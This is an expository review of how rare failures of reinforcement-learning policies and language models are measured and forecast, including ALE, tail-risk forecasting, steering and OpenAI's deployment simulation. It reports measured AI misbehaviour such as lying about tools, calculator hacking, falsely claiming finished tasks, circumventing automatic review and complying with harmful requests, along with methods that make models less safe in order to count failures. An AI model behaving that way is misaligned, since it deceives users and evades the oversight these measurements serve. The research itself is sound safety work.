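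A record of violations during training also covers many earlier versions of the policy. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian and a variant called PPO-PID finished with similar results, but PPO-PID broke the cost limit less during training on every task where either method broke it. On a task where a humanoid must keep to a speed limit, three of the four methods went over the cost limit during training, but all four met it at the end. These violations matter a great deal if training happens on a real robot, but they don't show how often the finished policy fails.

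A drone experiment by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues shows that reward can be a poor guide to the incident rate. They trained some controllers with a safety filter, a program that corrects dangerous commands before the drone carries them out. Controllers trained without the filter broke a safety limit in 82.8% of training steps, and those trained with it in 0.22%. In evaluation with the filter on, neither group broke any limit, and their returns were similar, at 200 and 214. With the filter off, both groups broke limits, so the low violation rates were those of the controller and filter combined. The return of the controllers trained with the filter also fell from 214 to 31 when it was off.

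### Different conditions of use

The incident rate also changes when the policy runs in conditions that were absent or rare in training. GS and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the sensor readings and commands of a robot in a version of Point Goal. They counted an episode as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task or went over its safety budget. A policy trained with PPO failed in 10.6% of episodes under normal conditions and in 47.9% with errors in both the readings and the commands. Errors in the commands alone made almost no difference.

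Such a change can even reverse which policy is safer. In their simulated car task, the PPO policy went over its safety budget in 19.5% of episodes under normal conditions, and the PPO-Lagrangian policy did in 3.7%. With the larger of two levels of sensor error, the PPO policy went over in 13.8% of episodes and the PPO-Lagrangian policy in 20.4%. A developer who picked the policy that was safer under training conditions would have picked the more dangerous one for use with poor sensors. The comparison covers one trained policy per method, so it is weak evidence about the methods in general, but with 10,000 episodes per test, the reversal for these two policies is not due to chance.

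### Constrained reinforcement learning

*Constrained reinforcement learning* tracks safety separately from the task. Each step has a reward and a safety cost, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average cost per episode is at most a limit d. The most common approach combines the two in a single objective, called a Lagrangian:

average return − λ · (average cost − d)

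The number λ works like the penalty C, but the training algorithm adjusts it. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit d. It raises λ if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below, then updates the policy using the new λ. The developer chooses how much danger to accept instead of guessing how many points to deduct for an incident.

Training with a constraint often keeps the average within the limit. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 23 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, compared with 3 for ordinary PPO, but PPO-Lagrangian often earned much less reward. Olukola and Rahimi's constrained tutor had a return of 0.600, the most it could earn without breaking the rule, and broke the rule in 0.07% of episodes. When they trained the tutor without the constraint and blocked the forbidden action afterwards, its return fell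 almost to zero because it had barely learned to choose the other action.

If the cost is 1 for an episode with an incident and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the incident rate p, so the constraint limits p directly. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this form with a limit of 3% for simulated robots that could fall over, topple a block or get caught in a trap. The method earned about as much task reward as ordinary reinforcement learning, or more, with far fewer failures during training. Some failures occurred even with a limit of zero, mainly because the network that predicted danger was inaccurate early in training.

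A limit of 1 in 100,000 would be much harder to enforce. If the policy's true rate were ten times that limit, a batch of 1,000 episodes would still have a 90% chance of containing no incident, and the algorithm would then lower λ as if the policy were safe. *BCPPO* (2026) notes the related problem that rare events leave some of the algorithm's cost estimates based on little data.

### Why an average limit is not enough

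Most benchmarks use a cost that accumulates over an episode, such as the number of steps spent in a hazard zone. Limiting the average cost does little to limit the worst episodes. *SteinGate* (2026) explains that a policy can stay within the limit by offsetting rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs. For example, a policy with a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and zero in the rest has an average of 25. The limit is even weaker if the cost doesn't reflect severity. If a scrape and a fatal collision each count as one contact, a limit of 25 contacts permits a fatal collision in every episode.

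Tetteh and Fleming measured how large this problem is in practice. They tested policies from five standard constrained methods on three navigation tasks, with 100 episodes per trained policy and a cost limit of 25. On one task, the CPO policy met the limit with an average cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for almost three quarters of the total cost. The policy also performed the task poorly, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best methods.

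On another task, where the robot pushes an object, a different method had an average cost of only 8, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 76 and accounted for about 95% of the total cost. No navigation policy kept the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes within the limit.

### Measuring the tail

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the ten with the highest cost in every hundred. *Value at risk* is the cost that a policy exceeds in no more than a chosen share of episodes, so limiting it limits how often the cost goes above a threshold. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists these two and the variance as the most common risk measures in the field.

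Which policy appears safer can depend on the measure. All three policies in this table have an average cost of 10, well within a limit of 25.

| Cost per episode | Average | CVaR, worst 10% | Chance of exceeding 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 100 in one episode of 10, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 in one episode of 100, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 1% |

Under a rule that no more than 5% of episodes may exceed 25, the policy in the last row passes and the one above it fails, although the last policy's accidents are ten times as severe. Both policies fail under CVaR, but they have the same score.

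A CVaR of at most 25 guarantees that no more than 10% of episodes exceed 25, so limiting CVaR is a cautious substitute for limiting that share directly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead bounds the share using only the average and variance of the cost. This bound is easy to calculate but can be very loose. For the policy in the middle row, which exceeds 25 in 10% of episodes, the bound is 80%.

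CVaR also gives no more information than the average when incidents are rare and the cost is 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise. If the probability of an incident, p, is below 10%, the worst tenth of episodes includes every incident, so the CVaR is p / 0.1, exactly ten times the average. To focus on events that happen once in 100,000 episodes, the developer would have to average over the worst 1 in 100,000, which takes millions of episodes to estimate. Tetteh and Fleming's figures each rest on ten episodes out of 100, and a test of 100 episodes would miss an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 about 90% of the time. Tail measures help with moderately rare, severe episodes, but developers still need to count the rarest ones.

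Reducing the tail can also be difficult. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint in navigation, including some that used CVaR directly. As the constraints tightened, the policies earned almost no reward, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above 130. They had more success on four locomotion tasks, where one method brought the tail within the limit in every training run on three of the four, without a collapse in return. They suggest that the tail is controllable when safe, well-rewarded episodes are common. But each locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the tail, and no navigation task did, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the results.

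### When training metrics help

The training record is much more useful if incidents are frequent, the reward penalizes them heavily enough, and the training conditions resemble the conditions in which the policy is used. At an incident rate of 1 in 10, a halving of the rate could be detected as quickly from average return as from counting incidents. In CRAX, where safety costs were common, PPO-Lagrangian kept its average cost in Point Goal between 23.3 and 25.0 across a wide range of training settings.

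The developer can log rarer incidents separately from the reward. Suppose the last 100,000 training episodes contain 50 incidents. The incident rate is then 1 in 2,000, known to within about 28%. This rate applies to the versions of the policy that ran in that period, with their exploration noise. If it carried over to the final policy without noise, running that policy for 20,000 episodes would produce about ten incidents, so the run would reveal a large difference. The developer can also use the log to find where failures occur, as Uesato and colleagues did when they used the falls of weaker agents to find those of stronger ones.

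Some studies have tested whether measurements made during training predict later performance. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) examined models that predict the results of a robot's actions. It set thresholds for two diagnostic measures on some tasks, then used them to identify good checkpoints (saved versions of a model) on other tasks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for good and bad checkpoints, was 0.90 when the thresholds were set on two or three tasks and ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 when they were set on only one.

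*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) found that five of eight training runs with identical code collapsed, meaning that their return fell sharply, while the error on held-out data kept improving. The first version of the study had reported a correlation from a single run, but it did not hold in the others. A training metric calibrated on one run or one task is therefore likely to fail elsewhere.

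These two studies predict success or return, not incidents. *RACE* (2026), which scores checkpoints of robot policies without running them, likewise compares its scores with success rates on tasks such as putting a pan on a stove. Testing whether a metric predicts an incident rate of 1 in 100,000 would take far more data. Measuring that rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes 10 million episodes per checkpoint, so a study of 20 checkpoints would need 200 million.

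Choosing a checkpoint by its test results introduces a further error. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* selected its final checkpoint from six finalists, each tested in 100 scenarios per task, and states that its confidence intervals do not correct for the selection. If all six finalists had a true failure rate of 10% on one task, the best of them would show a rate of 6% or less slightly more than half the time by chance. The developer can avoid this bias by retesting the chosen checkpoint on new episodes and reporting only that result.

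## How are rare failures of language models measured?

A language model's answer to a prompt depends partly on chance. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software draws one at random, and this repeats until the answer is complete. If P(x) is the share of prompts in use that are x, and f(x) is the probability that the model's answer to x is a failure, the overall failure rate is

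Σ P(x) · f(x)

This is the same sum as for driving scenarios, with prompts in place of scenarios.

### Failures across prompts and failures at one prompt

Most methods estimate only part of this sum. Some keep the prompt fixed and estimate f(x), the failure rate on that prompt. Others draw prompts at random and estimate how many of them lead to a failure, usually making the model pick the most probable token every time, so that each prompt either always leads to a failure or never does.

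Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a coding agent's answers contains a security flaw. If every prompt has that same failure rate, a user who gets a flawed answer can run the prompt again. But if one prompt in 10,000 fails every time, running it again doesn't help. A test of 10,000 different prompts would find one failure on average in either case, so the developer can't distinguish the two cases by the count alone. Running a single prompt 10,000 times would find a failure 63% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second.

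Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much testing a single answer per prompt can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, first taking one answer built from the most probable tokens and then drawing 10,000 answers at random.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
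|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts in the last column if even one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so the column doesn't show that Llama-3.1-8B usually complies with harmful requests. But someone who can easily repeat requests thousands of times will get a harmful answer to most of them.

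### Zero failures in a few thousand samples

Developers mostly measure rare failures by direct sampling, and the count is often zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives two examples. One study found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of OpenAI's o4-mini after anti-scheming training. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lists attempts to circumvent automatic review at 0.0%.

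By the rule of three, zero failures in 2,800 runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 1,070 failures per million similar runs. A reported failure rate of 0.0% gives no upper bound unless the report also states the number of samples.

Finding no failures both before and after a change also can't show that the change helped. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write more secure code, and 2,000 samples typically contained no failure, whether they came from the original model or the fine-tuned one. They needed a few hundred thousand samples in total to confirm that the failure had become rarer.

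### Estimating the rate across prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied the rate across prompts in a setting simple enough to check. The models had one, two or four layers, far fewer than a commercial model. The prompts were random strings, such as English words drawn at their usual frequencies, and a "failure" meant predicting one particular token next. The chosen tokens had rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

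The reference values for the true rates came from running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts. Even these are rough for the rarest tokens, which occur only about four times in that many runs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, in which direct sampling would almost always find nothing.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They calculated which changes to the prompt would make the target token more likely, sampled prompts with more of those changes, and reweighted the results.

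Another method estimates the failure rate without searching for a prompt that fails. For each run, it records the vector that the model's last step uses to calculate the prediction, and splits that vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run. From 65,000 runs this makes 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. The count is right only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. With many more samples, the estimates stopped improving before they matched importance sampling, probably because the two parts were not independent.

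On the four-layer model, the best importance-sampling method was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with about 9 for the artificial vectors and 14 for a constant guess. These factors come from the root-mean-square error of the logarithm. They make the methods look slightly more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known rates.

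Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for failures, because searching can't find some of them. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, nobody can find a prompt that gives a particular hash, so importance sampling would return zero. The probability of that hash is still easy to estimate, because the outputs are spread almost evenly over all possible hashes.

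*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to the same problem. The method moves toward the target token in stages, but it varies the model's internal vectors instead of the prompts. The variations follow a distribution fitted to the model's real vectors, so a poor fit biases the estimate.

When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, the artificial vectors could do better, because they tend to overestimate rates. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough might prefer that bias, but it would waste effort when ranking many minor failures.

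These methods need access to the model's internals, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only its answers. It uses a second, openly available model to turn a short list of random numbers into the tokens of a prompt. Small changes to the numbers give related prompts, so splitting can move in stages toward prompts with longer or more repetitive answers. Eshra and colleagues estimated how often such answers occur from as few as 200 evaluations. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

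The prompts don't have to resemble what users write, and the estimated rate changed substantially with the model that generated them. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A developer may have only 1,000 test prompts but expect 100,000 after deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest test prompts to estimate how risky the worst of those 100,000 will be. They measure a prompt's risk by the probability p that the model's answer to it is a failure, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. These probabilities are informative even if the test produced no failures, because a prompt that fails once in 10,000 answers is riskier than one that fails once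 in a million.

The method relies on *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the average of many random numbers tends toward a normal distribution, and the largest of them tends toward one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, in which the share of values above a threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises.

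They first convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, the Gumbel assumption means that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n prompts should have a score that about one prompt in n exceeds, so setting S to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

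In terms of probabilities, −log p(n) is proportional to n^(1/a), so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts n multiplies −log p(n) by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts fails once in 10,000 answers and the tenth riskiest fails once in a million. We would expect the riskiest of 100 prompts to fail about as often as the tenth riskiest of 1,000. If the riskiest prompt's failure probability is p = 10^(−k), then k falls from about 6 to 4 as the number of prompts grows from 100 to 1,000, and each further tenfold increase should reduce k by another third of its current value.

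| Number of prompts | k | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (observed) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The same line also estimates how common prompts with a given level of risk are. In this example, about one prompt in 2.4 billion would produce a failure at least half the time. But when the line is fitted to only two points, a small change in the test results can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest test prompt had produced three failures in 100,000 answers instead of ten, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1 in 370. Fitting the line to ten points makes the forecast steadier, though it still depends on which prompts were in the test.

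Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. As a stand-in for all harmful answers, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

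A smaller experiment sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword, which is closer to counting real failures. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt receives one answer, which is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If 100,000 prompts each produce a failure once in 100,000 answers on average, it is 63%. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

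Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will be riskiest in use. Suppose 1 in 50,000 prompts is of a very risky kind. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one, while 100,000 prompts in use would include two on average. If the test misses that kind, the line describes only the less risky kinds.

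They tried the method on real user messages marked as toxic, counting an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In Jones and colleagues' main experiment, only 34% of the forecasts were too low. The prompts in that experiment all came from one model following fixed instructions, so they probably varied less than real messages do.

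### Measuring a failure where it is common

Several methods estimate the failure rate at one prompt by altering the model until the failure becomes common, then inferring how rare it was in the original model. One of them, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) by Reichherzer and colleagues, reverses the fine-tuning that made the failure rare.

The main example uses Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, fine-tuned to write code that compares two secret tokens in the same amount of time whatever they contain. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because an attacker could learn about the secret from how long that test takes.

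Call the model before fine-tuning M and the model afterwards N. At each step of an answer, ALE calculates d(u) = log p_M(u) − log p_N(u) for every possible next token u. This is large for tokens that fine-tuning made much less likely. ALE then draws the next token from

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α · d(u) − log Z_α

where Z_α makes the probabilities add up to 1. At α = −1 this is the fine-tuned model, and at α = 0 it is the original one. Positive values continue past the original model, so tokens that fine-tuning suppressed become more likely than they ever were.

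Suppose an answer is a single choice between a secure and an insecure token. The odds of the insecure token are 1 to 1,000 in M and 1 to 10,000 in N, and each increase of 1 in α multiplies them by ten. The developer could measure the failure rate and the slope of its logarithm at some positive α, then extrapolate the logarithm linearly to α = −1, where the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

| α | Failure rate | Expected failures in 1,024 samples | Inferred rate at α = −1, per 10,000 |
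|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1% | 10 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 9% | 93 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 50% | 512 | 50 |

Failures at α = 0 are too rare to measure. They are common at α = 3, but the failure rate there is approaching its 100% maximum and rising more slowly, so a line extended back to α = 0 is too shallow and gives a rate 50 times too high. The best place to measure is where failures are as common as possible before the curve starts to bend.

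ALE looks for this point without using a grader to label answers. It draws samples at a range of α values, 128 at each in the main example, and measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of M using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_α / p_M) over the sampled answers. If the only change were that failures became more common, the failure rate could be calculated from this divergence. For example, if M fails once in 1,000 answers and the altered model always fails, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9.

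Real answers also change in other ways, so Reichherzer and colleagues used this curve only to choose α, not to estimate the failure rate. They chose the highest α before the slope of the log rate started to change, which was 4.5 in the main example. They then drew 1,024 new samples at that α, and the grader (a program that parses the code) found 124 failures.

The slope comes from the same 124 failures. For each one, ALE calculates how fast the log probability of that exact answer changes with α. It does this by adding up, over the answer's tokens, the difference between d for the chosen token and the average d at that position. The average over all failing answers is the slope s of the log failure rate. This works because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, and sampling already draws each of them in proportion to its probability. With α* as the measuring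 point, the estimated rate at any other value β is

P(β) = P(α*) · e^((β − α*)s)

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Of the 41 rates, 29 were for short expressions and 12 were for whole functions, and the lowest was close to 1 in 100,000. Each estimate used about 1,000 labeled samples, while direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands. For the short expressions, finding the measuring point took about 2,600 additional unlabeled samples per case. Some of the disagreement may come from the direct counts, because a few included very few failures, in some cases only five, and a rate based on five failures could be off by a factor of two or three.

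### When failures take several forms

ALE also reweights the same 1,024 samples, as in importance sampling. This requires good coverage of the target model's failures, but not a straight line.

Reweighting worked well for the short expressions, which usually had one form of failure, but a whole function can be insecure in several ways. This table shows five of the twelve results for functions, which Reichherzer and colleagues took from a secure-coding benchmark. The last column is the share of failures in the direct count whose program also appeared among the altered model's failures.

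| Task and checkpoint | Direct rate per 10,000 | Straight line, relative to direct rate | Reweighting, relative to direct rate | Share of failures reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 329, later | 1.2 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 502, later (step 8) | 1.0 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 502, later (step 9) | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 329, earlier | 39 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 400, later | 1.9 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

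In the first row, reweighting gave a rate about 80 times too low because the altered model's failures included none of the programs in the direct count. In the second row, reweighting gave a rate 11 times too high. The straight line came close in both rows, but probably partly by luck. In the first row, it started from the same failing programs as reweighting, and those programs accounted for only about a hundredth of the rate it gave.

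The last column requires a direct count, so a developer who needs ALE won't have that column. A large gap between the two estimates suggests that at least one is wrong, but it doesn't show which. The line was much better in the first row and worse in the fourth. Estimates that roughly agree can also both be wrong. In the third row they were within a factor of three of each other, and both were far too low.

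### Other ways to make failures common

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed Qwen 3 4B in several proportions with a version that had lost most of its tendency to refuse, and fit a line to the measured failure rates. They took harmful requests that the original model had not complied with in 100 attempts, and used the method to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method sorted the requests as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples. This shows that the method can rank prompts by risk, but not how accurate its estimated rates are.

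A reader commented on their post that the line could miss a form of failure. Suppose the original model uses one insult once in a million answers and another once in 100,000, and the less safe model uses only the first. Mixing in the less safe model makes only the first insult more common, so the line gives an estimated insult rate of 1 in a million, but the true rate is 11 times higher.

Angell and colleagues steer the model toward harmful answers by adding a vector to its internal activations as it runs. They can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings by the cross-entropy method, then reweight the answers to correct for the steering. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. They drew 10,000 direct samples per prompt, which is too few to check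 estimates of much lower rates.

They also found that an accurate rate for one prompt is a poor predictor of the rates for similar prompts. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was about 1 in a million, but for the riskiest of 25 rewordings it was 19%. If one user in 1,000 chose that rewording and the rest used the original, the overall rate would be about 200 times the rate for the original prompt.

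*Iterative unalignment* changes the model's weights instead. Steering needs examples of the harmful behavior, which may be hard to get if the behavior is very rare. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, iterative unalignment needs no such examples, only a measure that improves smoothly as the model gets closer to the failure. It adjusts the weights to improve this measure while limiting how far the altered model moves from the original.

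The study tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For the simplest events, in which certain tokens appear in the answer, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at rates below 1 in 10 million, with training included. On GPT-2, 95% of estimates at those rates were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

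*Weighted ensembles* leave the model unchanged. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers at once and pause at intervals to group similar ones. They copy answers from groups with few members and drop some from crowded groups. If they replace an unfinished answer of weight 0.01 with ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.001. Adding up the weights of the failures at the end gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, however well the answers were grouped.

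The grouping affects how much sampling the method saves. For a toxic story with a probability of 1.24 in 100,000, grouping first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as direct sampling, because the first words of a story poorly predict how toxic it will become. Even with the best grouping, estimates from separate runs had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself.

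Leaving the model unchanged lets the developer reuse the samples if the definition of a failure becomes broader. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, the true rate rose to 2.89 per 10,000. Two of their ensemble's groupings each gave an estimate of 2.85 from the existing samples. Two methods that had altered the sampling to find the original failures gave estimates of 1.13 and 1.21.

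| Method | What it changes | Lowest rates tested | Reported saving over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposals | activations | about 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times |
| Logit-path extrapolation | mixes in a less safe model | about 1 in 100,000 | up to 30 times, for sorting prompts |
| ALE | reverses fine-tuning | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1,000 labeled samples instead of hundreds of thousands |
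| Iterative unalignment | weights | 1 in a billion | over 800 times, below 1 in 10 million |
| Weighted ensembles | nothing | about 1 in 100,000 | about 2 times |

These savings can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different models and tasks. Direct sampling also needs more samples as failures become rarer, so a method tested on rarer failures can show a larger saving without being better.

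### Larger models and longer tasks

Most of these tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, partly because checking an estimate takes many direct samples. They also used short answers. ALE was tested on one model, Qwen3-8B, which wrote expressions and short functions.

Long tasks make reweighting harder because the weight of an answer is a product over all its tokens. If the altered model makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely. Small differences between answers can therefore produce enormous differences in weight. Conversations add another difficulty because the user's next message depends on the model's answer. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user, but the estimate would then depend on how realistic the simulation is.

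Access is less of a problem for developers, who have their own models' weights and token probabilities. An outside auditor who sees only the answers can't use any of the methods in the table. The auditor can still use splitting on generated prompts, as Eshra and colleagues do, but this doesn't give a failure rate for real prompts.

All the methods require the developer to define the failure beforehand, and most need some way to make it more common. An estimate of how often an agent leaks passwords won't count the times it deletes files because it misread a folder name. Making some failures more common could itself be dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum warn, for instance if the agent being tested has access to real systems.

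The definition of a failure also has to be one that a grader can apply accurately. ALE's main example meets this requirement because a program can recognize an equality test. For harmful answers, the grader is usually another language model, which makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a direct count would give about 11 times the true rate, however many samples the developer drew.

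## Can the rate in use be forecast before release?

A language model's failure rate in use depends on what people ask it. Before release, the developer has no public conversations with the new model, but it has records of conversations with the previous one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether replaying those conversations with a new model gives a good forecast. OpenAI announced the results in June 2026 and has included forecasts of this kind in its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

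### Replaying old conversations

The researchers call the method deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model writes the next answer, and a grader (GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model) checks it for each kind of misbehavior. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the rate it finds with the forecast.

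The method forecasts the rate as Σ P(x) · f(x), where P is the old model's mix of conversations and f gives the new model's failure probabilities. Apart from random variation, the forecast is right if people use both models in the same way and the new model behaves the same in simulation as in use.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excludes business accounts, the Codex coding agent and conversations with attached files, so the rates don't apply to those uses.

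The study tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. One of these is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search.

### How close were the forecasts?

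The researchers registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 in advance. The first two were that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay as it was with GPT-5.2, and more accurate than forecasts from OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts. The third was that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 answers.

The team registered its first forecasts before the release in March 2026. In April it improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts, before any member had seen the real results. This table shows seven of the 20 categories, in flagged answers per 100,000.

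| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but that rate tripled too, to 21 times the forecast.

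Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation calculated from the study's figures is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

The results did not support the first hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast better than assuming unchanged rates. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measures how improbable each forecast makes the observed count, so errors in common categories weigh most. The fabricated facts category had a large effect on the average, and without it the simulation would have scored better.

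Evidence for the second hypothesis is weak. The simulation was more accurate than the difficult-prompt forecasts in 6 of the 9 categories that both covered (p = 0.047). But the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they found and corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the results, although the correction improved those forecasts.

The simulation was better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, 13 of the rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of these, and the difficult prompts did for 7. The simulation was right in all five cases where the methods differed. If the methods were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about 6% of the time, by the coin-toss calculation for paired comparisons. Only four of the 13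 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the other nine are retrospective.

A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts were right in 16.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently or because the simulation is unrealistic. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product:

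forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay of own conversations) × (replay of own conversations / real rate)

The first factor measures the change in conversations, and the second measures flaws in the simulation. The two can partly or fully cancel. If the first were 2 and the second 0.5, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

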